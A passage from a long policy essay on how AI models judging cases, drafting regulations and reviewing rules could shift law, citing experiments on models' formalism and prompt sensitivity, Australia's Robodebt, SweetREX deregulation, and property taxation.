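However, the judges favored plaintiffs more than a coin flip would have. In the 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap. In their own summary of the work, published by Lutzi (2023) on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, they mention some bias toward plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. Sympathy does not explain this bias, because the experimenters also varied which side was more likeable and, unlike in the war crimes case, found no detectable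 effect. The judges may have disliked limiting what an injured person could recover.

More accurate judging could thus cause substantive drift. If GPT-5 had replaced those judges, the cap would have applied to people injured in accidents more often, although no legislature had lowered it or extended it to new cases. Whether this drift would be adverse is debatable, because defendants are often human too, and a legislature that enacts a cap presumably wants courts to apply it. But an injured person who had relied on how courts actually behaved would be worse off, and could not have learned of the change by reading the statute.

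The models' perfect score under the South Dakota standard is the odder result. Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of the errors they count may be judges using the freedom that a standard gives them. By giving the same answer every time, the models in effect turned the standard into a second fixed rule. According to the summary on Lutzi's blog, the human judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended instead to follow the older rule about the place of the accident.

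These comparisons somewhat favor the models. The judges had only 50 minutes, and a federal judge would normally leave a technical question like this to a law clerk. Klerman and Spamann had also described their experiment publicly years before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the problem may have been in the model's training data.

### Law or justice, depending on the instruction

Equity means departing from a rule, or softening it, where applying it strictly would be unjust. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested how people and AI models weigh equity against the rules. Its six experiments used short written cases to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and produced about 50,000 decisions.

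Unlike people, the models did not balance law and justice. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Posner and Saran had failed with prompts that asked the models to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do, but here such prompts made the models somewhat less formalist. Even then, the models remained far more rigid than people.

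These models applied the rules strictly when told to, but they could drop them just as completely, so it is misleading to describe them simply as formalists. If a court used such a system to draft its judgments, the balance between law and equity would depend heavily on a sentence or two of instructions, which a court administrator or a software company might have written. After 1933, Carl Schmitt's advice to read the German code in a National Socialist spirit could take effect only if judges across the country accepted it. A new instruction to a shared drafting system could take effect everywhere on the same day without anyone having to publish it.

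Katz and Zamir did not test whether the models would follow an instruction to treat one group of people worse, and developers train their models to refuse some requests of that kind. The models would probably follow a subtler instruction, such as one to give more weight to commercial certainty, because many respectable judges think it deserves more weight.

Training also gives models leanings before anyone instructs them. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object to using LLMs as authorities on language because private interests shape the models. These leanings can differ greatly between companies' models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions on an old problem in contract theory, whether someone who has promised to do a job should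 break the promise for a better offer if they can fully compensate the other side. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 percent of cases.

These systems were advising a party, and a court would not decide the case by asking whether the breach was wise. But contract theorists have argued about that question for decades, both answers are respectable, and a court that changed AI suppliers could move from one to the other. GPT-5 was perfectly consistent here too, so a model's consistency is little evidence that another model, or a human judge, would agree with it.

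Katz and Zamir also found far less variation in the models' decisions than in the humans'. They mostly regard this consistency as a virtue, as would a litigant whose case depends on which judge is on duty. But disagreement among judges is useful because it alerts appeals courts and lawyers that a question is open. If every trial court in a country used one model, its answers could look settled just because the record contained no conflicting decisions.

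### Words without a settled meaning

GPT-5 achieved its perfect score on a problem that had a legally correct answer, but most of the evidence that AI interpretation is unstable comes from questions that do not have one. For example, Judge Newsom asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi took five contract questions that Arbel and Hoffman had put to AI models and tried 2,000 rewordings of each. Each model's answers varied considerably with the wording. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) examined two disputes and showed that slight edits to the question could easily change a model's answer.

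The largest of these tests is *Prompting from the bench* by Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), a later version of *Not ready for the bench*. It used 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies to test whether 15 models would judge a policyholder's loss to be covered. Each model received every scenario in nine wordings, including a yes-or-no question, the same question with the options reversed, and statements to agree or disagree with. Of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario, only nine produced the same answer to all nine wordings.

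That figure overstates the problem a court would face. The 15 models included GPT-2, from 2019, and several that had received no training beyond predicting text. Three models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Some of the wordings would also confuse a person, such as the one asking whether the model disagrees that somebody is *not* covered, and a judge is unlikely to phrase a question that way. GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the scenarios. But even with the four most troublesome wordings removed, the models gave fully consistent answers in only a third of cases.

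Purushothama and colleagues also had answers from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each scenario. When they used the best possible cutoff to turn GPT-4's probabilities into a yes or no, its response to the plain question matched the majority view 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61 percent.

In one of the scenarios where GPT-4 and people differed sharply, GPT-4 was the less rigid judge. An artist fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, presumably because paint is not water, but GPT-4 strongly favored paying her. A model may follow a rule strictly when its application is clear and still stretch a word further than most people would.

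Current models are probably steadier than those in these tests. In a comparison of older and newer models on simplified criminal cases, GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the order in which it saw the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and GPT-5.2 showed a weaker effect. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examined sensitivity to wording outside law and concluded that part of it comes from how researchers score the answers, since the variation fell substantially when another model graded them by meaning. This may not explain the result of Purushothama and colleagues, who had checked their scoring method against full answers by hand.

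The evidence on vague standards is thinner. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in eight decided federal appeals was ambiguous, and its answer differed from the court's in four. Eight cases are too few to show much, and the model is old. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports a newer study by the law professor Christopher Buccafusco and two computer scientists. They compared chatbots' and people's judgments of what is reasonable, the standard that the invented tribunal had to apply to the tenant's notice. The chatbots did well in some areas, but the researchers also found worrying trends.

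Current models can still judge the same conduct differently when a rule appears among many others. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had AI models judge whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with a long set of rules that included it. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only a rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked all of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which include the same rule, it found none.

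Nearly all such inconsistencies were lenient, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. Liao and colleagues tested rules for chatbots, but a housing code is also a long set of rules, many of which protect tenants. A system with the same weakness would overlook some violations by both landlords and tenants that it would recognize if asked about them directly, but landlords more often have a lawyer who can point it to the right paragraph.

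Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal argument swayed every major AI model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. Good argument also sways human judges, as it is supposed to, but a judge who sees that a tenant has no lawyer can ask her questions and think of the argument she missed. A model that ignores the parties' circumstances would give an advantage to whoever had the better brief. AI drafting could reduce that advantage if both sides had equally good tools.

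### One day late with the rent

Suppose a tenant has rented the same apartment for nine years. Her lease lets the landlord end the tenancy if the rent does not arrive by the first of the month. One month her employer pays her late, and the landlord receives the rent on the second. Rents in the neighborhood have risen, so he returns the money and asks the court for possession of the apartment.

On a formalist reading, this is an easy case, and the landlord gets the apartment. The rent arrived after the date set in the lease, and both parties had agreed to that consequence. The employer's delay and the tenant's nine years in the apartment are irrelevant because the lease does not mention them.

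A judge applying equity would ask what the clause is for. It secures the rent, which the landlord could have had with a day's interest. He would lose almost nothing if the tenancy continued, but the tenant would lose her home if it ended. The judge would therefore let her stay if she paid the rent, the interest and perhaps the landlord's costs. English courts of equity developed this remedy, called relief against forfeiture, over several centuries.

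An AI judge could reach the same result as a human judge wherever a statute or a clear precedent provides for relief, since a formalist applies lenient rules as strictly as harsh ones. The two approaches differ when the tenant needs leniency that no written rule provides. A human judge can adjourn the hearing for a week to give her time to find the money, or press the landlord to settle. If the landlord had accepted late rent before, a judge might also decide that he had given up the right to insist on the date. None of these changes the lease or the law. In the terms of Posner's lecture, an opinion in her favor would contain the official story about waiver and omit the judge's reluctance to evict her.

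Human judges have often been strict too. In *Graf v. Hope Building Corp.* (1930), a bookkeeper's mistake had left a mortgage interest payment $401.87 short. The lender waited until the grace period ended, then demanded the entire loan. New York's highest court allowed this, writing, "Stability of contract obligations must not be undermined by judicial sympathy." Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo dissented, arguing that a court of equity should not help the lender profit from a slip. Lawyers still cite his dissent. A court that always followed one model's draft would produce no dissents for later courts to reconsider.

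Strict enforcement would also affect tenants who never go to court. A landlord who expects a judge to excuse one day's delay has little reason to sue over it. If he knows that the court's system will enforce the date every time, he has reason to sue whenever a new tenant would pay more. Many tenants would then leave, or agree to a higher rent, without a hearing.

The burden would also fall unevenly. In the invented city where AI-run firms hold most of the leases, those firms would pay by automatic transfer and almost never be late, while people get sick, misread dates and depend on employers who pay them late. A system could enforce the same deadline against everyone without bias and still evict mostly humans. A tenant's own AI agent could prevent many of these lapses by paying her rent on time, but only if the money is in her account.

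### Codified justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predicted a change of this kind before LLMs could write judgments. They distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on a judge's moral discretion in each case, from "codified justice", which favors standardized decisions. Courts have always practiced both, but Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI will shift the balance toward codified justice because it offers efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality.

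The shift to AI decisions would probably reinforce itself. As people got used to fast, uniform decisions, they would come to value speed and uniformity more, and discretion would start to look like favoritism. That would make it easier to hand more cases to AI, which would make decisions more uniform still. For example, a tenant evicted for paying rent one day late might once have had the sympathy of her neighbors and a local newspaper, but twenty years later the same people might think the system had worked properly.

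The experiments by Posner and Saran and by Katz and Zamir fit the first part of the argument, since the models standardized decisions that human judges had left to discretion. The experiments did not test whether the public's values would shift to match. People might instead resent a system that treats an honest mistake like a deliberate default, and vote for politicians who promise to restrain it.

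Codified justice also has strong advantages. Discretion let Louisiana's registrars turn away Black voters, and an experienced landlord's lawyer may know which judges are lenient. A judge's sympathy helps a charming tenant more than one who is awkward, foreign or unpleasant. Strict rule-following also counts against one of the main fears about AI judges, that they will bend the law to suit themselves or their owners. GPT-5 never applied South Dakota's standard creatively, though it had the opportunity.

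Legislatures could correct much of this formalism by writing leniency into the rules. A statute could give every tenant five days' grace, and an AI judge would grant it to all of them, including tenants a human judge would have disliked. A tenant who paid on the sixth day would still be late, but a second provision could tell courts to weigh the landlord's loss against the tenant's. That provision would be a standard, and the models might apply it as they applied South Dakota's standard, by settling on one answer and repeating it.

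Re and Solow-Niederman also consider dividing the work between human and AI adjudicators, but warn that this creates new difficulties. A housing court could let an AI system decide whether rent was late and reserve requests for relief for a human judge. That would preserve equity if tenants knew they could ask for relief and the judge had more than three minutes to listen. In his lecture, Posner wanted people to decide at least the close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." However, a formalist system would not classify the late tenant's case as close, so someone else would have to notice that it needed a human judge.

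Many existing statutes and leases are harsh as written, and their drafters could assume that judges would soften them in hard cases. Judges often did so by adjourning, encouraging a settlement or finding a technical ground, and seldom recorded the real reason. Legislators who wanted to preserve the present balance by writing all of these exceptions into law would therefore have the same incomplete record to work from as a model trained on judicial opinions.

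## Regulations and benefit rules written or applied by machine

Even a legislature that tried to write every exception into law would leave many details to others. The US Congress, for example, counts people who live together as one household for food stamps if they "customarily purchase food and prepare meals together". The government adds up the income of everyone in a household, so this definition can determine whether a person gets anything. But Congress did not define "customarily". The Department of Agriculture issues regulations under the statute, each state turns those into a manual for its caseworkers, and programmers turn the manual into software that calculates the benefit.

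Suppose two friends share an apartment and cook together on Sundays. Under their state's manual, caseworkers treat roommates as one household if they share more than half of their meals. The programmers need a yes-or-no answer, so they write a question for the online form about whether the applicant buys and prepares food with anyone at home. One of the friends thinks of Sunday dinner and clicks yes. The program adds her roommate's wages to hers and rejects her application. Nobody involved defied Congress, but Congress chose neither the threshold in the manual nor the question on the form.

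The public sees less of each successive step as a statute is turned into regulations, then guidance, then software. An American agency must usually publish a proposed regulation and consider comments on it, and people harmed by the final version can ask a court to review it. Agencies can issue most manuals and other guidance without inviting comments, and hardly anyone outside the agency sees the software. Substantive drift can begin at any of these steps, and an applicant who looks up the statute won't see it because the wording hasn't changed.

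### Rules that programmers encoded by hand

The best-documented failures come from systems much simpler than today's AI, in which people specified every rule. In September 2004 Colorado began using new software to decide who qualified for food stamps, medical assistance and other benefits. The law professor Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that by April 2007 programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied treatment to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits found in no federal or state law. Another ended food stamps for people with past drug problems, in violation of Colorado law. In all, the software made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

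Citron argues that programmers in this position make policy, usually without meaning to. They have little legal training and have to simplify the rules, which can change who qualifies. If the agency had announced the same change as a regulation, the public would have had a chance to object.

Programmers disagree about simple rules as well as complicated ones like benefit rules. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would ticket the driver for speeding. The programmers worked separately with the same speed data and limits. Their programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. Although a speed limit is a number, the programmers still had to decide whether one mile per hour too fast counts, and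 whether ten minutes of steady speeding is one offense or hundreds. The results varied less, but still differed, among programmers who received a specification that lawyers had reviewed.

In Australia, the problem was a formula that officials chose deliberately. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The law based welfare payments on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records showed income over longer periods, usually a year. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 during six months of work, and correctly reported no income during six months on benefits, would seem to have hidden A$500 a fortnight. The government would send her a debt notice, and she would have to find old payslips to disprove it.

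Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that this averaging did not comply with the statute. From 2017 a tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. The government did not appeal, and a loss on appeal would have been public. In November 2019, in a case Victoria Legal Aid ran for Deanna Amato, the government conceded and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month.

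By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. It agreed to repay that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation under a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021. In 2023 a royal commission, an official public inquiry, reported on how the scheme had lasted so long and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims another A$475 million.

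Robodebt was adverse drift on a national scale. Parliament had not changed how benefits depended on income, and recipients kept their right to appeal, but for four years many of them had to repay money they did not owe. A current AI system asked to check the debt formula against the statute would probably have noticed the conflict, as the department's lawyers did. But officials continued despite the lawyers' advice, so a better check would not have been enough.

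### AI that drafts new rules

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an early example of a law written by a chatbot. The ordinance was harmless and stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Its sponsor revealed after the vote that ChatGPT had written it.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule could go from an idea to White House review in 30 days. That process can now take months or years. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. At a staff demonstration in December 2025, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He had it produce a sample proposal,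 but a staff member recalled that the proposal seemed to lack the text that would become law.

A reviewer is more likely to overlook a changed phrase than a missing regulation. For example, a draft might require operators to report a gas leak "promptly" where an engineer would have insisted on one hour. Catching that requires someone who knows pipelines, and the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The remaining staff would be reviewing drafts faster than before, and would be tempted to defer to the drafts, as judges are.

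According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January. No finished regulation is publicly known to have come from the Gemini plan since then. By August 2026 the department was using AI agents to sort public comments on its proposals and detect whether they were favorable, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). ProPublica quoted two federal technology officials who doubted the department's claim to lead the government in AI drafting, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

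In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a new office to help write and amend laws with AI. The government expected AI to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. It planned to connect the country's laws with court rulings and data on public services, so that AI could track what each law does in practice and suggest amendments.

Such a system could remedy policy drift. An American version might have flagged every year that inflation was eroding the minimum wage. But its designers would have to choose which effects to track, and a system that tracked business costs more closely than wages would recommend different amendments. The rulers of the Emirates also face no competitive national elections, so voters there have less power to correct a bad choice.

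### AI that looks for rules to remove

Governments have gone further in using AI to review existing rules. The best-documented federal example is SweetREX, which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office set up under Elon Musk, presented to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, an economics undergraduate created the tool, which ran mainly on Gemini. It examined regulations section by section and recommended keeping each section or deleting all or part of it. Agency staff then reviewed the recommendations, and the software turned their responses into draft legal documents.

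The staff's instructions became public after the legal group Democracy Forward requested them. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) describes deleting the rules that the tool had flagged as "the default case". Reviewers who agreed with deleting a section only had to select "agree" and fill in a few administrative columns, while those who wanted to keep it had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential. To delete a section that the tool had recommended keeping, they had to write about one sentence.

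A few extra sentences are little work for one section, but they add up for someone reviewing hundreds on a deadline. The staff made the final decision in every case, which would have satisfied a requirement of human approval, even though the form made one answer easier than the other.

The tool mainly checked whether a statute required each section, which also favored deletion. Congress often permits an agency to make rules without requiring any particular one. The statute giving the housing secretary general rulemaking power, for example, uses the word "may". A protection that officials chose to add under such a power could be lawful and still fail the test. Of the nine criteria that guided the tool's analysis, one weighed a rule's costs against its public benefits. Others concerned burdens on business, harm to innovation, and whether the agency had exceeded its authority.

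According to DOGE's slides, the model had more than 8,000 words of instructions. Some material in the released copy was withheld under an exemption for internal deliberations. The tenants whom HUD's regulations protect had no chance to comment on these instructions. Katz and Zamir had found that a sentence or two could make a model disregard either the rules or fairness.

How much SweetREX changed is unclear. PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List* cites a 2025 Washington Post report that the tool had been used for decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's rules in under two weeks, and to write all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But a decision in a spreadsheet does not repeal a rule, and FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, from May 2026, quotes a person familiar with the documents who could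 not tell whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. HUD's list of its AI systems does not include SweetREX.

DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's plan for 2026 targets 702 rules. That is a large number by past standards but far below DOGE's goal. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), the Treasury Department has reported having its own tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

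Anyone who follows the government's official register can see when a regulation is deleted. For the statute it implements, though, the deletion looks like drift. If HUD deleted its rules on how a landlord must respond to a disabled tenant's request, Congress's ban on discrimination against that tenant would still be in force word for word, but she would have to persuade a court of what the ban requires instead of pointing to a rule.

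### Reviews in the states

State and city projects have mostly dealt with less contentious material. Ohio was early to use AI this way, searching a state code of about 17 million words with a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte. Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024) reports that the tool found thousands of pages of rules for lottery games that nobody had played in decades. Ohio's lieutenant governor thought the state could eventually cut its code by a third. Texas has since announced an AI review modeled on those in Ohio and Virginia, starting with occupational licenses, according to Pioneer Institute's *Using AI to Reduce State Regulations*.

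Virginia's AI review of its regulations lasted less than a year. Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered it in July 2025, and a supplier of the software told *Reason* that the tool was neutral, "an administrative lawyer in a box". *Executive Order 17 (2026) Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026), issued by his successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded Youngkin's order and all guidance on the AI pilot, effective July 1, 2026. Agencies must still review each regulation every four years, publish a notice and take comments. Spanberger's order does not forbid them to use AI for this.

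An elected official in Virginia could still easily stop the state's AI review of regulations, because the state had employees who knew how to review them without AI, having done so line by line before 2025. Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order* reports that the state cut 26.8 percent of its regulatory requirements before the AI review began. Stopping would be harder for a government that had relied on AI for twenty years and no longer employed people who could do the work without it.

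Stanford's RegLab may have done the most careful work of this kind, in its search for reporting requirements in state law. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes how RegLab researchers scanned 500 million words of state statutes. In California, the number of required reports had grown by 400 percent since 2000, and agencies may never have completed 30 percent of the ongoing ones. The researchers tested their tool with San Francisco's city attorney, and the city then cut or simplified more than a third of its reporting requirements. New York's governor ordered a similar cleanup in July 2026.

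Most of these reports should probably be eliminated. One took 3,500 hours of staff time and cost more than $870,000. However, a duty to report also helps outsiders learn what an agency is doing, and an unread report on evictions or denied benefits could matter a great deal once someone suspects a problem. The download counts that the researchers collected in California do not capture that value. A similar measure of use in 1910 would have missed the importance of the Fifteenth Amendment, which was then rarely enforced.

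AI also explains rules to the people who have to follow them. In May 2026 Texas launched a website that uses AI to help people find the rules and forms for their profession or activity, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Texas Regulatory Efficiency Office (TREO) Launches New AI-integrated Interactive Website* (2026). This could help a hairdresser who cannot afford a lawyer more than deleting any number of rules would. It also adds a step between the rules and the people following them, and most users will not check the rules themselves. In 2024 New York City's chatbot for businesses, built on a much older model, wrongly told employers that they could legally take a share of their workers' tips. Workers whose employers believed the chatbot lost that protection in practice, at least until somebody complained.

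### Comments, reasons and the courts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must give reasons for a regulation and respond to significant comments, and courts can set the regulation aside as arbitrary if the reasons are poor. One staff member who attended the Gemini demonstration recalled that the presenter dismissed most of the introductory text in the department's rules as "word salad". Agencies explain their reasoning in that text, so it is a large part of what courts review.

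Agencies can receive a very large number of comments on a proposed rule, and they now use AI to sort them. SEJ reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. That helps with thousands of copies of the same letter, but agencies are not supposed to decide rules by counting votes. A nurse who supports a proposal but points out that small clinics cannot buy the required equipment has written a significant comment, and a count of supporters would hide it. In its slides, DOGE went further and promised staff that they could choose which arguments "should be in the Final Rule" from the groups the software had made. The public would keep the right to comment, but a comment's influence would depend on how the software grouped it.

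Ascher suggests testing the AI by having it summarize comments on past regulations and comparing the results with what staff found at the time. He also proposes that agencies avoid AI wherever checking its work would take as long as doing it. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a proposed rule fits one court decision, but not an assurance that it fits all of them. By that standard, a plan to automate nearly all the work on a regulation would rarely be acceptable.

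Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." The duty to give reasons works partly because an official who has to defend a rule in writing may discover that it is indefensible. An AI system can write a respectable defense of almost any rule, including one that an official chose for reasons no court would accept. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

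*FAR from the APA*, a commentary in Notice & Comment, explains that courts can strike down a rule if the agency considered factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, but an agency that relies on a commercial model may not know which factors affected the output. It adds that agencies often buy AI under purchasing rules for ordinary commercial products, and that those rules are poorly suited to making a supplier disclose its training data.

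Human officials hide their motives too, and judges sometimes find out. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because internal emails and other records showed it was contrived. Prompts could reveal motives just as well. Ascher wants the officials who review an AI draft to see the prompts behind it. If a court could see them too, it would learn whether someone had asked for the best rule or for the best argument for a rule already chosen.

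### When compliance becomes its own evidence

Judges who rely on a well-written explanation may be repeating a pattern that the American sociologist Lauren Edelman found in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little detail about how to comply. Large companies responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Some of these measures helped and others were mostly for show. Over the following decades, courts came to accept the existence of these measures as evidence that a company had not discriminated. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the content of the law comes from the organizations it is meant to control.

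Edelman and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to companies' structures over time, often without asking whether the structures worked. They deferred most when the plaintiffs had little power, and when they had to assess the organization without direct evidence of what it had done.

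A company with a real grievance procedure may well discriminate less, so this does not prove that the judges were usually wrong. In a study of 708 workplaces, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) found that giving particular people responsibility for diversity helped women and Black employees become managers, while diversity training did little. A judge would therefore have been right to count assigned responsibility as evidence of fairness, but mostly wrong to count training.

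AI could make such evidence much weaker. A large landlord might use one AI system to choose tenants and another to document that its choices are fair. The second system would write the policy, log every decision, explain every refusal and run a monthly bias test of its own design. The housing agency would review thousands of these files with a third system, trained to recognize a good file from files that similar software produced. A tenant who sued after a refusal would face a spotless record. In Edelman's period, an equal-opportunity office at least cost the employer money, so a judge could infer some effort, whereas the landlord's file would cost almost nothing.

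If all three systems used the same model, the test would probably miss whatever the screening missed. The rule against discrimination would then gradually become a rule about keeping good records, a form of conversion that no one would need to intend.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that determine who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk, but in most cases the provider will assess its own compliance, with no outside examiner. Public authorities can investigate later. Self-assessment is common for industrial products, whose faults tend to be noticed because the product breaks, but applicants wrongly rejected by benefits software may never learn of the mistake.

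However, AI could also remove one of the main reasons for judges' deference, which was that they could not see how a company made its decisions. For decades, American fair-housing groups have sent pairs of people who are alike except for their race to ask about the same apartment, to see whether the landlord treats them differently. An agency could test a landlord's AI system the same way, using thousands of invented applicants in an afternoon. The landlord's paperwork would not affect the result, as long as the agency wrote the applications itself and the software could not recognize them as a test.

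### Code that outsiders can read

Colorado's 900 wrong rules can also be used to argue for putting law into code. Citron could report a number because each error was in a particular place, where someone could find it and correct it for everybody. If hundreds of caseworkers had each misunderstood the rules differently, nobody could have counted the mistakes, and correcting one caseworker would not have helped another's clients. A program also cannot dislike an applicant. Louisiana's registrars turned Black voters away with a test that had no fixed content, and they could not have hidden the same policy in published code for long.

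Some computer scientists and lawyers have tried to write law as code from the start. *Catala* (2021), by Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, describes a programming language for statutes that puts the code beside the legal text it implements, so that a lawyer can check one against the other. When they used it to encode French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official implementation. Mathematical proof can go further and establish that a program does exactly what its specification requires. But someone must still write the specification and decide, for example, what "customarily" means for two friends who cook together on Sundays.

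An LLM that decides cases directly has only part of this advantage. It contains no line of code for "customarily" that a lawyer could read, and its answer may change with a new version or a different prompt. Outsiders can still test it by submitting the same case many times with one fact changed, which they could not do with a caseworker. A safer design would use AI to write ordinary code, which people would examine and publish before it decided any cases. That code would still be as strict as any other program. For example, it could not excuse a late form from someone who had been in the hospital unless the agency let a caseworker override it.

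Robodebt is the hardest case for those who rely on inspection. Its central step was a division by 26 that was easy to check, and welfare advocates and journalists were publicly explaining the mistake by early 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years after that. Inspection helped after Amato had lawyers and a court whose ruling the government could not quietly ignore.

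## What a property title still gives its owner

A register records who holds the title to a house or shares, but tax, planning, corporate, insolvency and compensation law determine what the title is worth. Owners still tend to feel safer than the Australians on benefits, who depended on how officials applied a formula, because a register or an account statement shows what belongs to them. The shared-law argument relies heavily on the security of ownership, since people who could no longer earn wages would have to live on what they own.

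The owner of a house can live in it, keep other people out, rent it out, sell it, add a room to it, or knock it down. Lawyers often call ownership a bundle of rights, because an owner can lose or give away one of these rights and keep the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes some common variations. A mortgage lets the lender take and sell the house if the borrower stops paying. An easement can let a neighbor cross the land, and the neighbor keeps that right even if the land gets a new owner.

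Some philosophers dislike describing property as a bundle of rights, either because they think ownership is a single relation between a person and a thing or because they fear people will value property less if they see it as a set of separable rights. Others accept the metaphor but consider the right to exclude the most important part of the bundle. However, an owner can keep that right and still be unable to afford the house.

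Planning law limits how an owner may use land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a historic building that its owner may run as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not replace with a skyscraper. If public agencies also made most of the other decisions about the building, the nominal owner would be a steward. In *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the US Supreme Court upheld a village's zoning plan although a company complained that the plan had cut the value of some of its land from $10,000 an acre to $2,500. The company kept its title and received no compensation. Since 1992, American governments have normally had to pay when a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land, but courts weigh smaller losses case by case.

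### A house taxed as a data center site

In an invented example, a retired teacher owns a house worth $500,000. Her city taxes property at 1 percent of market value, so she pays $5,000 a year. Then developers start buying land in the area, and the assessor, the official who values property for tax, decides that her lot would sell for $5 million as a data center site. She now owes $50,000 a year under the same statute and rate. Her pension is $40,000 a year, so she has to sell, even though the register has named her as the owner throughout.

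The assessor could defend the new figure. A typical definition of market value, given in the Galveston Central Appraisal District's *Sec 23.01 Texas Property Tax Code*, assumes that the buyer and seller both know every use the property is capable of. A tenfold increase is also realistic. Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026) reports that land near a data center project sold for $10.2 million, about seventeen times its fair market value of $590,000.

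According to Bristow Beat's *Prince William County Discounts Real Estate Assessment of Digital Gateway Properties*, the Virginia county rezoned a group of rural properties for data centers and then assessed them at their "highest and best use as data center land". Its usual figure for such land was $1.5 million an acre. The finance office took off half because of lawsuits against the project, then 35 percent because the site had no infrastructure, then another 10 percent, a discount it said it gave all data centers. This left $438,750 an acre. The office valued the houses at $100 each because the developers planned to tear them down, even though people still lived in them.

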